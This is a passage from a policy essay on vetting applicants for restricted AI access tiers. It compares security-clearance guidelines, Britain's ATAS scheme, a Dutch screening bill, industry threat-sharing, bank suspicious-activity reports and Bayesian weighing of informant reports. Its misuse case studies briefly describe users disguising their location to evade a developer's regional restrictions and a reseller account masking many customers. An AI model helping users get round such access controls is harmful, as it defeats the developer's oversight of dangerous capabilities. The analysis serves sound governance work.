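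Secret or unproven reports can count against an applicant far more easily here than under the pathogen list. Under the guideline on criminal conduct, a credible allegation counts as evidence even if the applicant was never charged. The guideline on personal conduct goes further and lets an adjudicator combine adverse information from several areas when none of it would justify a refusal under any single guideline. Three weak reports about drink, debt and temper could therefore add up to a finding of poor judgement. But under the same guideline, it counts in the applicant's favour if the information is unsubstantiated or comes from a source of questionable reliability, and a decent adjudicator would apply that condition often.

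The mitigating conditions are the most useful part of SEAD 4 for developers to copy. Without them, a ground such as "unauthorised access to a computer system" would exclude many of the best security researchers, some of whom gained such access as teenagers. The conditions let the adjudicator admit these researchers without inventing an exception for each. They also show applicants which facts are worth presenting, although an applicant must know the allegation to make full use of them.

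The rule on doubt is more dangerous to copy, because every adverse report creates some doubt, even a false one. An applicant who can't see the report can't dispel the doubt, so an informant with a grudge can in effect decide the case. The rule makes some sense for classified information, where one bad approval can get people killed and nobody has a right to a clearance. Clearance applicants can also normally answer the allegations, in writing or at a hearing, so the rule applies only to the doubt that remains afterwards. A developer that adopted the rule without letting applicants reply would be much harsher than the government is.

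### Vetting by research field, without giving reasons

Britain vets foreign researchers according to what they plan to work on. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), many foreign nationals need a certificate before they can study or do research in sensitive subjects at postgraduate level. According to *ATAS Certificate*, a guide by the law firm DavidsonMorris, a visa application without one fails, and the applicant can't correct it after submission. The scheme began in 2007 with students whose subjects were relevant to weapons of mass destruction. The government later extended it to advanced conventional military technology and, in 2021, to researchers. Citizens of EU countries, the United States, Japan and a few other friendly states are exempt.

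The foreign ministry considers the project and the person together. According to a 2012 decision by the Information Tribunal, which hears disputes over access to official records, an applicant's nationality "may well be relevant", as may related international measures, and a "Denials Committee" deals with the more difficult cases. The ministry doesn't tell refused applicants its reasons, so a rejected engineer can't tell whether the problem was his topic, his country, his former university or something that somebody said about him. He may wrongly suspect an informant or change his topic unnecessarily.

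Refusals have risen steeply. The Guardian reported in March 2023 that the ministry had turned down 1,104 people in 2022, compared with 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016. Some of this must come from the extensions of 2020 and 2021, which brought in more subjects and people. The totals can't show how much of the increase comes from stricter judgement.

A breakdown by nationality and subject would help, and somebody requested one in February 2010. The ministry refused on national security grounds. Britain's information regulator upheld the refusal (ICO, *Foreign and Commonwealth Office*, 2011), and the tribunal dismissed the appeal. The argument for secrecy is a real one, because a table of refusals could help a weapons programme identify which nationalities and subjects attract the least attention. But without the table, outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar applicants alike. A developer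 would face the same choice if asked to publish its refusals by country.

Refused applicants can seek judicial review, as with most decisions by British ministers. The court would examine whether officials acted lawfully and reasonably, and would be reluctant to make its own judgement about the danger. Judicial review is also a slow and expensive route for a student whose course starts in September.

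A refusal can also affect applications made many years later. The FCDO, as the foreign ministry is now called, keeps data from student applications for 20 years and uses it to consider any later application for a certificate. If someone's first application failed because of a mistake, the same mistake could count against him again when he is a professor, and he still might not know what it was.

### The Dutch attempt to write the grounds down

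In 2022, the Netherlands announced a plan to screen researchers and master's students in sensitive fields. The bill, the *Wet screening kennisveiligheid* ("knowledge security screening act"), went out for public consultation in April 2025. It deals with the same danger as ATAS but sets out the grounds for refusal in its text.

The minister would have been allowed to consider only five things: whether the person was under sanctions; whether he had committed a relevant crime; whether he had ties to, or was influenced by, a state, if the minister had concrete indications that it was trying to acquire sensitive technology; whether he had failed to cooperate; and whether his "personal conduct and circumstances" gave reason to doubt that his access would be safe. The minister would also have had to limit how far back officials could look, and to decide within four weeks, or eight at most.

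Four of the five grounds are fairly specific, but the one on personal conduct could cover almost any adverse report, so the list limits officials less than the word "only" suggests. The bill also gave officials many sources to draw on for that ground, including intelligence data, criminal records, public sources and information from the applicant's referees. The ground on cooperation is risky because an applicant who doesn't know what officials suspect may give an incomplete answer to a vague question, which they could then hold against him.

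Still, the bill treated refused people better in some ways than the British scheme does. Officials would have had to destroy most personal data within two years, although they could have kept a record of a refusal for 15. The university would have learned the outcome but not received the full decision. A refused person could have appealed to the country's highest administrative court.

The bill applied to everyone regardless of nationality. The current coalition had agreed to screen only researchers and doctoral students from outside the European Union, but the education minister, Rianne Letschert, told parliament in June 2026 that such a limit was legally untenable. Press reports sometimes missed that the bill covered all nationalities. For example, *Plan to screen students working with "sensitive tech" scrapped* (Pascoe, 2026) described a plan to screen 8,000 "foreign" students and researchers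 a year.

Letschert's letter, the Dutch government's *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), also abandoned the broad screening. The government had not found a way to specify precisely where screening was necessary, so there could have been far more checks than planned. Deciding whether a line of research is sensitive takes people who understand the science, the security threat and the geopolitics, and there are too few of them. The education inspectorate, which was supposed to supervise the scheme, could not say whether it would be able to, partly because it didn't know what the bill meant by "access". Universities had also complained about the bill. NWO-I, which runs national research institutes, called it disproportionate and unworkable, and pointed out that the framework for assessing people was still missing, so the institutes didn't know how officials would apply the bill's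 five grounds.

Letschert confirmed on 30 October, in the Dutch government's *Stand van zaken haalbaarheidsanalyse screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), that she is now studying a narrower version of the screening. According to Vox magazine's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026), she wants a shorter list of technologies and may leave students out. She is also considering making universities run their own access policies instead. The national academy of sciences and the main research funder welcomed the narrower approach but warned that screening could still lead to discrimination. Letschert hopes to tell parliament in spring 2027 whether the narrower screening can work.

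In November, Bergshoeff (2026) reported in *Kennisveiligheid* that a study the education ministry commissioned from the research institute RAND Europe warns against leaving screening entirely to universities. Researchers and students can easily falsify their CVs, and Cursor's *fraud complicates screening at universities* (2026) adds that universities lack the expertise to screen people. Letschert's June letter cited an earlier study which found that universities check CVs and references less than identity documents. AI developers are in much the same position, because they can check an applicant's passport but have fewer ways than a government to find out whether the applicant's career is real.

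### Which approach suits an access scheme

The pathogen list is by far the most consistent. Two officials who look at the same conviction should reach the same answer, and a third can check them afterwards. Under SEAD 4, two careful adjudicators can weigh the same drug use or foreign relative differently and both be following the rules. Outsiders cannot tell how consistent the British scheme is.

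Refusing people only on recorded grounds is consistent but misses some who should be refused, and a developer would miss more of them than the FBI does. The FBI can match fingerprints against criminal records, whereas a company in San Francisco vetting a tester in Jakarta may have nothing better than a web search and a sanctions list. If it refused only people with a recorded conviction, it would refuse almost nobody and would accept people it had good evidence against. So a developer needs grounds that describe conduct and can be established from several kinds of evidence. This makes third-party reports more important to it than they are to the pathogen programme, which is a reason to define the conduct tightly.

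Nationality is the easiest way to keep the number of checks down. Britain uses it to decide whom to vet, so ATAS doesn't vet a British or American citizen who has the same intentions as a refused applicant. The pathogen list bars nationals of a few listed countries for their nationality alone. SEAD 4's guideline on foreign influence instead covers relatives, money and loyalties abroad, which can count against an American citizen too. The Dutch government found that it couldn't lawfully limit screening by nationality and couldn't manage to screen everyone.

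A developer is better placed to avoid this dilemma because it already checks every applicant for its restricted tiers, so it doesn't need nationality to decide whom to check. Sanctions or export controls, such as the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic, may require it to refuse some people, and in those cases it should give the law as the ground. Beyond that, it has no good reason to treat a passport as evidence of intent. Doing so would also make malicious reports more effective, since an adjudicator who already distrusts an applicant's country needs less persuading about the applicant.

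The systems also differ in what a secret report can be about. In the pathogen programme, it has to lead to a recorded fact or to a federal suspicion on one of three subjects. Under SEAD 4, it can concern almost any part of a person's life, but the applicant can cite mitigating conditions and usually gets a chance to reply. ATAS applicants get neither published limits on what a report can be about nor an explanation afterwards. Breadth and secrecy are each tolerable up to a point, but together they leave the applicant with no protection except the official's good sense. From what OpenAI and Anthropic publish today, their cyber schemes are closer to ATAS than to either American system.

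The best starting point for a developer is probably a short list of prohibited conduct, in the style of the pathogen programme, with mitigating conditions borrowed from SEAD 4 and no catch-all ground. A short list may eventually omit something important. If a report reveals a danger that the list doesn't cover, the developer can add a ground, publish it and apply it to everyone. It may have to hold one application for a few days while it does so, but that delay is much less harmful than letting adjudicators invent grounds privately after reading the accusation.

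### Sample grounds for a cyber tier

The list below is illustrative. No developer uses it, and the ten-year limits are placeholders. A developer could refuse an individual who:

1. in the past ten years, broke into or damaged a computer system without the owner's permission. Good-faith research under a published disclosure policy doesn't count, and neither does an accident that he promptly reported.
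2. in the past ten years, supplied an exploit, malware or stolen login details to someone he knew would use them illegally, or went ahead despite clear warning signs that the person would.
3. gave an unapproved person the use of a restricted AI model, or deliberately evaded a developer's monitoring.
4. is under sanctions or export controls that forbid the developer to serve him, or is applying on behalf of someone who is.
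5. knowingly lied in the application about his identity, his employer or his permission to test a system.

The grounds for refusal exclude debts, health, political opinions and criticism of the developer. They also exclude nationality, except where the law in the fourth ground requires it to be considered.

In the invented case, the colleague's report concerns the second ground. Even if it is entirely true, it doesn't yet meet that ground, because the colleague hasn't said what the researcher knew about the buyer or whether the researcher ignored warning signs. The colleague may be able to answer those questions if somebody asks.

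## Gathering adverse reports and recording where they came from

The former colleague can explain how he knows about the exploit sale only if the developer has kept his name and a record of what he said. Vetting staff easily lose these details. One employee reads the letter, another summarises it, and by the time the adjudicator opens the file, it may contain only the words "suspected exploit sales". The adjudicator then can't tell whether the source witnessed a sale or repeated a rumour.

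### Who might know something

A developer could hear adverse information about an applicant from seven kinds of source.

| Source | What it can know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own monitoring | What someone asked the model to do, and what it did | Often doesn't show why, or who was typing |
| Another AI developer | The same, about its own users | The recipient usually sees a summary, not the logs |
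| A government agency | Criminal records, intelligence, sanctions | May give a conclusion without the evidence |
| A customer that must report misuse | How its staff used the model at work | May blame an employee to protect its own access |
| A commercial risk database | Court records, sanctions lists, press stories | Mixes up names and keeps old errors |
| A referee | How the applicant behaved on a shared job | The applicant picked him |
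| An unsolicited informant | Things said or done in private | May have a grudge, or be repeating gossip |

The alleged exploit sale shows why a developer can't ignore informants and use only better-documented sources. The researcher could have made the sale without using an AI model, being arrested or appearing in the press, in which case only people close to him would know. A referee might be one of them, but few applicants would name a referee who knew something like that, so a damaging remark from a referee is surprising enough to be worth a phone call.

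Government warnings pose a different problem, because the developer may not know what they are based on. An agency that calls an applicant "of concern" may have intercepted his messages, or it may have read the same newspaper article as the developer's staff. The developer should at least ask which of the developer's published grounds the warning relates to, and whether the agency has its own evidence. An agency can often answer both questions without revealing secrets.

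### What usage logs leave unclear

The developer's own logs don't depend on a witness's memory or credibility, but a case from Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report shows their limits. In May 2026 the company discovered that a researcher outside the United States was using Claude to plan experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. It had thousands of the researcher's messages, written over several weeks, which showed that the researcher worked in a credible institution and that the group probably had physical samples of the virus. The researcher had also hidden their location by connecting through American servers, and had signed up with a privacy-focused email service under an automatically generated username.

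Even this much evidence didn't establish what the research was for, since such work could help health authorities spot a dangerous natural strain or help someone create one. The disguise doesn't establish it either, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in the researcher's region, and anyone there who wants to use it for any purpose has to hide their location.

Anthropic described five such biology cases and banned the accounts in all of them, but said it was not claiming that the scientists intended harm. It could ban the accounts without deciding what the scientists intended because it had clear evidence that they had evaded its regional restrictions. A developer that later vetted one of these scientists could fairly count the evasion against them, but would have no basis for recording that they worked on biological weapons.

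A developer relying on logs can also misidentify who did what. In another of the five cases, the account belonged to a reseller, and more than a dozen unrelated customers sent tens of thousands of messages through it within days. One customer drafted a grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. If the developer had recorded that application under the name on the account, it would probably have named the wrong person.

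A report can quickly lose its caveats in press coverage. The roughly 35 research efforts that KEYT reported came from activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. Anthropic called most of them "ordinary civilian science" and said that only some had notable dual-use potential. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons, which Anthropic had not alleged. Anthropic had withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. If it had published them, a firm that collects damaging press stories could have added the newspaper's version to its files, and another developer might have read it there without seeing the original.

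Numbers lose their context in the same way. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a risk score from 0 to 100 to each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. Up to 35 points are for the threat the user poses, which includes his technical skill and efforts to avoid detection as well as how clear his intent is. Up to 35 more are for how much the model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 are for the actual or potential impact. Most of the points therefore measure something other than intent. This makes sense for ranking attackers whom Anthropic has already identified. But the study included no legitimate users, so it can't show how an honest penetration tester would score, and a skilled one might score quite high. A developer that received only a "risk score 60" from another company would know very little about the user.

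### Warnings between AI companies

AI companies have a formal channel for warning one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), six companies have taken part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

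Forum members may share three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks. The second is capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The third, "threats", covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. The Forum gives "potential threat actors" as an example of this third category, which is the most likely to include a warning about a person.

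According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice*, most of the information members share is technical and doesn't concern individuals. In limited circumstances, it can include personal data, such as online identifiers, a user's prompts, the model's answers, and the times of suspected misuse. These details could be enough to link a warning to an applicant, especially if he used the same email address with two companies.

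Members may use the information they receive only for nine listed purposes, and vetting applicants is not among them. One of the purposes, threat detection, includes "threat actor profiling", so a member could argue that it covers comparing an applicant with such a profile. The Forum hasn't said publicly whether it would agree. It would be better to settle this openly than to leave it to each company's lawyers.

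An adjudicator who receives a warning about a "threat actor" also needs to know whether the person tried to build a weapon or a rival product. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect competitors who copy their models by collecting the outputs. Anthropic argues that copying is dangerous because the copies lack the original's safeguards, and that seems right, but copying also costs the companies money.

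The Forum has not disclosed how many of its members' warnings concern identifiable people, how much evidence a member needs before sending one, or whether the sender must correct a warning that turns out to be wrong. It also has not disclosed whether any company has refused a customer because of a warning. It sets no fixed period for keeping personal data. People can ask it to show, correct or delete what it holds about them, but few refused applicants would think of writing to a trade body they have never dealt with. The Forum can also decline these requests, for instance to protect someone else's privacy.

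These gaps will matter more as the channel grows, because each new recipient may still hold an error after the sender has corrected it. In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum announced plans to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership and, as needed, to set up further channels with governments.

### What banks do with suspicion

Banks have shared suspicions about customers for decades and on a far larger scale. In the United States, banks and other financial firms must send a *suspicious activity report* to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, when they suspect a customer of certain crimes. They filed 4.8 million reports in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), up from 4.3 million three years earlier.

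A bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a report, because doing so could alert a criminal, discourage banks from filing, or endanger the person who filed it. But the secrecy is narrower than many bankers assumed. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with the main banking regulators, confirms that a bank may discuss the underlying facts. It can ask a customer about the date, amount and recipient of a payment, or tell him that it is closing his account over suspected fraud. The customer may well guess from this that a report exists, but the bank must not reveal it.

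A developer could use the same distinction, but only if it records the facts separately from the report. If the only record of an event is a paragraph in an informant's letter, staff will find it hard to mention the event without revealing the letter.

For banks, it is also safer to report than to stay silent. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025 on firms that broke anti-money-laundering rules. Firms that report are protected from lawsuits over what they wrote, as FinCEN's *Disclosure Prohibited* explains for money-transfer and similar businesses. A cautious compliance officer will therefore report almost anything odd. AI customers who must report suspected misuse within a day, as OpenAI's biology customers must, have a similar incentive.

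Few of the reports seem to prompt further investigation. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, studied more than 640,000 reports from 2017 and found that about 4 per cent led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The banks pay for this system and want to change it, so they benefit from a low number. But according to TaxLive, the European police agency Europol found a broadly similar rate in the EU, where investigators looked further into only about 10 per cent of reports, a share that had barely changed since 2006.

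The American government stresses more flattering figures. In 88.6 per cent of the cases that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in fiscal 2025, a main subject appeared in at least one bank filing. These filings include routine notices of large cash transactions as well as suspicious activity reports. This is compatible with the 4 per cent figure, which is a share of reports rather than cases. Investigators can find bank filings useful in nearly every case and still never open most of them. Filings prompted only 11.7 per cent of the new IRS cases, so they mostly help with investigations that started some other way.

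The other 96 per cent of reports were not necessarily false. The police may have lacked time, or a report may become useful years later. Nobody can say how many were right, because law enforcement agencies mostly don't keep track. MeriTalk reported that, according to the US Government Accountability Office, FinCEN therefore can't tell banks whether their reports are useful. A developer can avoid this by recording what became of each report it receives. Otherwise, even after several years, it could be unable to tell its reliable sources from its unreliable ones.

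### When banks warn each other

American banks can also share suspicions directly with each other under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act. FinCEN issued new guidance on this in June 2026. According to *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026), a summary by the law firm McDermott, a bank can send another bank personal details about someone who isn't yet the recipient's customer, and the recipient can use them to decide whether to open an account. Neither bank has to tell the person about the sharing, and the law protects both from being sued for not doing so.

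The arrangement at least has clear rules. America's Credit Unions' *"Fraud" and the 314(b) Safe Harbor* explains that an institution must register with FinCEN, name a contact, check that the other institution has also registered, and have procedures to keep the information secure. FinCEN now says the safe harbor covers suspected fraud, but no court had tested this when American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* appeared.

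Banks use the power less than one might expect. More than 7,200 institutions have registered, but only about 65,000 (1.4 per cent) of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025 mentioned such sharing. Some sharing presumably leads to no report, so the true amount is higher.

Developers should copy the registration, the named contacts and the explicit statement of permitted uses. I would not copy the freedom to say nothing

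 to the person concerned. Someone whom one bank refuses can usually try another, whereas only a few companies offer the most capable models, and a single shared warning could reach all of them.

### Commercial risk databases

Banks also buy information. The London Stock Exchange Group now sells World-Check, a database of profiles of people and organisations that may pose a risk, compiled from sanctions lists, official records and press reports. A developer could subscribe and search for each applicant in seconds.

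The best-known error concerns the Finsbury Park Mosque in London, where the extremist preacher Abu Hamza was once active. New trustees took over in 2005, but years later World-Check still listed the mosque in its terrorism category. HSBC closed the mosque's account in 2014. The mosque sued Thomson Reuters, which then owned World-Check, and in 2017 the company apologised, accepted that the allegation of continuing links to terrorism was false, and paid £10,000 in damages plus legal costs. Because the parties settled, no court examined how much the profile had influenced anyone's decisions.

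In an American case of mistaken identity, a car dealer refused in 2011 to sell to Sergio Ramirez after the credit agency TransUnion flagged him as a possible match for a name on the Treasury's list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. It had put similar alerts in the files of 8,185 people who joined the lawsuit. In 2021 the Supreme Court let only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to outside businesses pursue claims over the alerts themselves.

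These cases show that a match should be the start of an inquiry. Staff should find the court record or article behind the entry, check that it concerns the same person, and record that document as the source. If they name World-Check as the source instead, the adjudicator may mistake a single old news story for an independent finding. The cases don't show how often such databases are wrong, since people sue only over errors they discover.

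### Legal limits on collecting and sharing

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to developers outside the EU if they offer their services to people in it. A developer that obtains personal data from a third party must normally tell the person concerned within a month, unless doing so would seriously impair the purpose of holding the data. The person can also ask for a copy of the data and any available information about its source. The developer can withhold some of this to protect other people's rights. That may cover an informant's name but is unlikely to justify withholding everything. The developer also needs specific legal authority to process data about criminal offences, so a private file of alleged hackers could be unlawful even if it is kept carefully.

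The GDPR also restricts decisions made solely by software if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, people can give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit-scoring firm SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A developer that rejects everyone above a certain risk score may therefore still be covered by the rule even if an employee clicks "refuse". It is less clear whether losing access to an AI model is serious enough to count, though for a professional tester it could be.

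The nearest equivalent in the United States is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers more than credit. A business that turns someone down because of a *consumer report*, which can include information about character and reputation, must tell them so and name the agency that supplied it. They can then get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes.

The Act may not apply to AI access schemes. It covers reports for certain purposes, chiefly credit, insurance, employment and transactions that a consumer initiates, and a professional who applies for a security tool may not count as a consumer. It also excludes a company's account of its own dealings with someone, so it probably doesn't cover a developer's warning about its own user. Whether it covers a shared industry list is less clear, because its definition of a reporting agency includes organisations that regularly assemble such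 information "on a cooperative nonprofit basis", which could describe a trade body that kept a common file on users.

An informant who makes a false and damaging statement about someone may have to pay compensation for defamation. English and American law generally protect a person who gives a warning in good faith to someone with a proper interest in hearing it, as the colleague would be doing if he believed his own account. He loses that protection if he acts from malice. A developer that passes the accusation on takes a separate risk, because the law generally treats someone who repeats a defamatory claim as responsible for it, even if they say they only heard it from others. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such legal uncertainty discourages sharing, and it wants clearer protections. Legislators could reasonably protect reports made in good faith, provided that they also require senders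 to correct their mistakes.

### A model intake record

Whoever receives a report should fill in a short record before an adjudicator sees the report. The last column of the example record below shows what the developer knows in the invented case.

| Field | What to write down | The researcher's case |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Name, relationship to the applicant, and who may see the name | Former colleague; name known to the developer but confidential |
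| Allegation | The source's own words, and the published ground they concern | Sold a working exploit to an unknown buyer; second ground |
| Basis of knowledge | How the source knows | Not stated |
| First-hand? | Whether he saw it, heard it from the applicant, heard it from others or inferred it | Not stated |
| Motive | Any quarrel, rivalry, payment or other interest | Not known |
| Dates | When the event happened, when the source learned of it, and when he reported it | Date of sale kept separately, as it could identify him |
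| Support | Documents, logs or other witnesses | None |
| Who else holds it | Everyone the source told, and everyone the developer told | Not known |
| Expiry | When to delete the report unless new evidence supports it | Six months after receipt |

Four of the nine entries show that nobody has asked the colleague enough questions. Staff should ask him open questions, such as "How do you know?" A question like "Did you see him sell it?" suggests the answer that would make the report sound strongest. Staff should also routinely ask about motive. The adjudicator needs to know if the colleague has fallen out with the researcher, although the report may still be true, and people often report a former friend only after a quarrel.

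The entry on who else holds the report helps the adjudicator avoid counting the same report twice. If the colleague also wrote to a second developer, which then passed on a warning of its own, the adjudicator would appear to have two sources when he had only one. The first developer can also use the entry to see whom to contact if the colleague later withdraws his claim.

An expiry date makes someone look at the report again. Six months is a placeholder, and a developer might reasonably keep a court judgment for much longer than an unsupported allegation. When the date arrives, staff should either find a reason to keep the report or delete it and ask everyone they shared it with to do the same.

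## Weighing a report the applicant has not seen

Even if the colleague's answers bring the alleged sale within a published ground for refusal, the adjudicator still has to judge how likely the researcher is to misuse the model. That likelihood depends on the report, how rare dangerous applicants are, and how often harmless people get reported. An adjudicator who has just read a vivid accusation can easily forget the last two.

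### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which here compare the number of dangerous applicants with the number of harmless ones:

odds of danger after the report = odds of danger before the report × likelihood ratio

The odds before the report come from the *base rate*, the share of all applicants who would misuse access. If 1 applicant in 1,000 would, the odds are 1 to 999. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of such a report about a dangerous applicant, divided by the chance of one about a harmless applicant. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

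In the usual notation, D stands for a dangerous applicant, H for a harmless one and R for the report, and P(R | D) means the probability of the report if the applicant is dangerous:

P(D | R) / P(H | R) = [P(D) / P(H)] × [P(R | D) / P(R | H)]

The rule is uncontroversial. The hard part is finding numbers to put into it, and the ones below are assumptions, not measurements from any real scheme:

- 10,000 people apply for the cyber tier, and 10 of them would misuse it.
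- The developer receives an adverse report about 30 per cent of the dangerous applicants.
- It receives one about 0.5 per cent of the harmless applicants.

The likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 0.5, or 60. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 999 by 60 gives 60 to 999, which is a probability of 5.7 per cent. So if the adjudicator knows only that the researcher is an applicant with one report against him, the chance that the researcher is dangerous is about 1 in 18.

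Counting people makes the result less surprising. The developer receives reports about 3 of the 10 dangerous applicants and about 50 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so about 17 harmless applicants have reports for every dangerous one who does. A likelihood ratio of 60 is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds that the researcher is dangerous by 60, but an adjudicator would be wrong to conclude that those odds are now 60 to 1.

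Some of the 50 harmless people did what the informant described but had a good reason. The likelihood ratio measures how well a report separates dangerous people from harmless ones, not whether the report is true.

The developer has no report on the other 7 dangerous applicants. An applicant with no report has a 0.07 per cent chance of being dangerous, compared with 0.1 per cent for all applicants, so the lack of a report is only slightly reassuring.

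### The same arithmetic with lie detectors

The US Department of Energy used polygraph tests to screen employees at its laboratories for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated how such a test would perform on an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, including 10 spies, the same base rate as in the invented case.

| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
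|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Strict, to spare loyal employees | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% |

The strict setting has a likelihood ratio of about 51, close to the 60 assumed for an informant's report, and leads to much the same result. Most people who fail are loyal, and most spies pass.

These figures overstate the polygraph's accuracy. They assume an accuracy index of 0.90 (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect), but the National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in laboratory data and expected real screening to do worse. It concluded that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and should not in itself be grounds for action against the employee. It also warned that too much faith in the test could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. Developers could likewise put too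 much faith in an applicant's empty file and relax theirs.

Doctors can screen with an imperfect test because they usually have a better one for the patients who test positive. The Council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up. But an adjudicator can follow up on an informant's report by questioning the informant, looking for traces of the exploit and asking the applicant for an explanation.

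The Department of Energy later cut its polygraph screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people produces fewer false alarms, even if the test is no more accurate.

### When a second report arrives

Suppose a second person, who has never spoken to the colleague, also reports the researcher. If this report also has a likelihood ratio of 60, the odds rise to 3,600 to 999, and the probability of danger rises from 5.7 to about 78 per cent. A second independent report can therefore justify a decision that the first could not justify alone.

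On these assumptions, only about one of the 10,000 applicants would have two independent reports. An adjudicator who sees several files a month with two reports should suspect that the reports are not independent.

The simplest explanation is that one report repeats the other. For example, a second developer may hear the colleague's accusation and pass it on as a warning. Intelligence officers call this *circular reporting*. Once the colleague has made his accusation, the warning is equally likely whether or not the researcher is dangerous. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the probability that the researcher is dangerous stays at 5.7 per cent.

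Reports can also be linked without anyone copying, because two honest people can misread the same odd behaviour. A harmless person who has been reported once is probably more likely than average to be reported again, for example because he writes exploits for a living, has an abrasive manner or once worked at a firm that later got into trouble. Suppose 10 per cent of harmless people with one report attract a second, instead of 0.5 per cent, while the figure for dangerous people stays at 30 per cent. The second report then has a likelihood ratio of only 3, and the two reports together give a probability of about 15 per cent that the applicant is dangerous.

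People are bad at making this allowance, even when they know where the information came from. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil gave 240 American adults invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, another read four that all cited the same expert, and a third read only one optimistic article. All three groups also read one pessimistic article.

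Readers of the four-expert articles were 15 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, than those who had read only one optimistic article. Readers of the single-expert articles were 13 points more confident, although they had heard from no more experts than the one-article group. The two-point difference was not statistically significant. The result held even among participants who identified every source correctly, so inattention doesn't explain it. In another experiment, asking people to identify the sources before they gave their opinion made no real difference.

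Some of this may be reasonable. Several journalists might quote the same expert because she is the best one, and four economists might all have used the same data, which would make their agreement little stronger as evidence than one economist's view. But Yousif and colleagues got the same result with student essays, whose supposed authors had no expertise to check a source. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus* (2022) describes later work by the psychologist Saoirse Connor Desai, who found a way to reduce the illusion.

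People did discount repetition when the claim concerned something a witness could see directly, so an adjudicator may judge repeated reports of an alleged sale better than repeated vague opinions that someone is "a risk". *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* used a mock social media site and found that people gave independent sources more weight than sources repeating one another as the number of claims grew. They treated the two alike when there were only a few claims, which is usually all an adjudicator will have.

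Telling staff to be careful is therefore unlikely to be enough. Before an adjudicator counts reports, someone should trace each one back to the person who first saw or heard something, and the file should list those people instead of the documents. If another developer won't say where its warning came from, the adjudicator should assume it may come from a source he already has.

### Grading the source and the information

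Intelligence services grade reports so that a reader who has never met the source can tell how far to trust each one. The best-known system is the *Admiralty code*, which British naval intelligence devised in the Second World War and NATO adopted. It grades the source with a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the information with a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). An F means the officer cannot judge the source, and a 6 means the officer cannot judge the information. A probably true report from a usually reliable source is a B2. The colleague has no record as an informant and nobody has checked his story, so his report would be an F6.

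Officers are supposed to grade the source and the information separately, since a reliable source can be mistaken and a liar can tell the truth, but they often don't. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, describes a US Army field exercise in which 87 per cent of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up 74 per cent, and a grade that common does little to help anyone choose between reports. In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course differed from the official answer about 15 per cent of the time for the source and 49 per cent for the information. A flow chart did not improve their ratings.

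In his own study, Samet asked 37 Army captains, who were about to finish an intelligence course, how likely a report was to be true given its rating. Their answers ranged from about 55 to 90 per cent for a "usually reliable" source, and from 15 to 70 per cent for a "not usually reliable" one. Each captain was fairly consistent when he repeated the exercise two weeks later, and they largely agreed on how the ratings ranked. So the code worked quite well for ranking reports but badly for conveying how likely they were to be true. The sample was small and the reports had almost no content, but it is hard to see why AI companies' staff would agree more closely on what "fairly reliable" means.

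Confirmation also heavily influenced the captains. They gave a report from an "unreliable" source an average 75 per cent chance of being true if other sources had confirmed it, and 14 per cent if the information was rated improbable. Circular reporting is therefore especially damaging under this code, because a rumour that comes back by another route can be rated 1, as if other sources had confirmed it.

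British police use a simpler system. Under the College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report*, officers grade the source as reliable, untested or not reliable. They then grade the information mainly by how the source came to know it:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The source knows it first-hand |
| B | The source heard it from someone else, and separate first-hand intelligence supports it |
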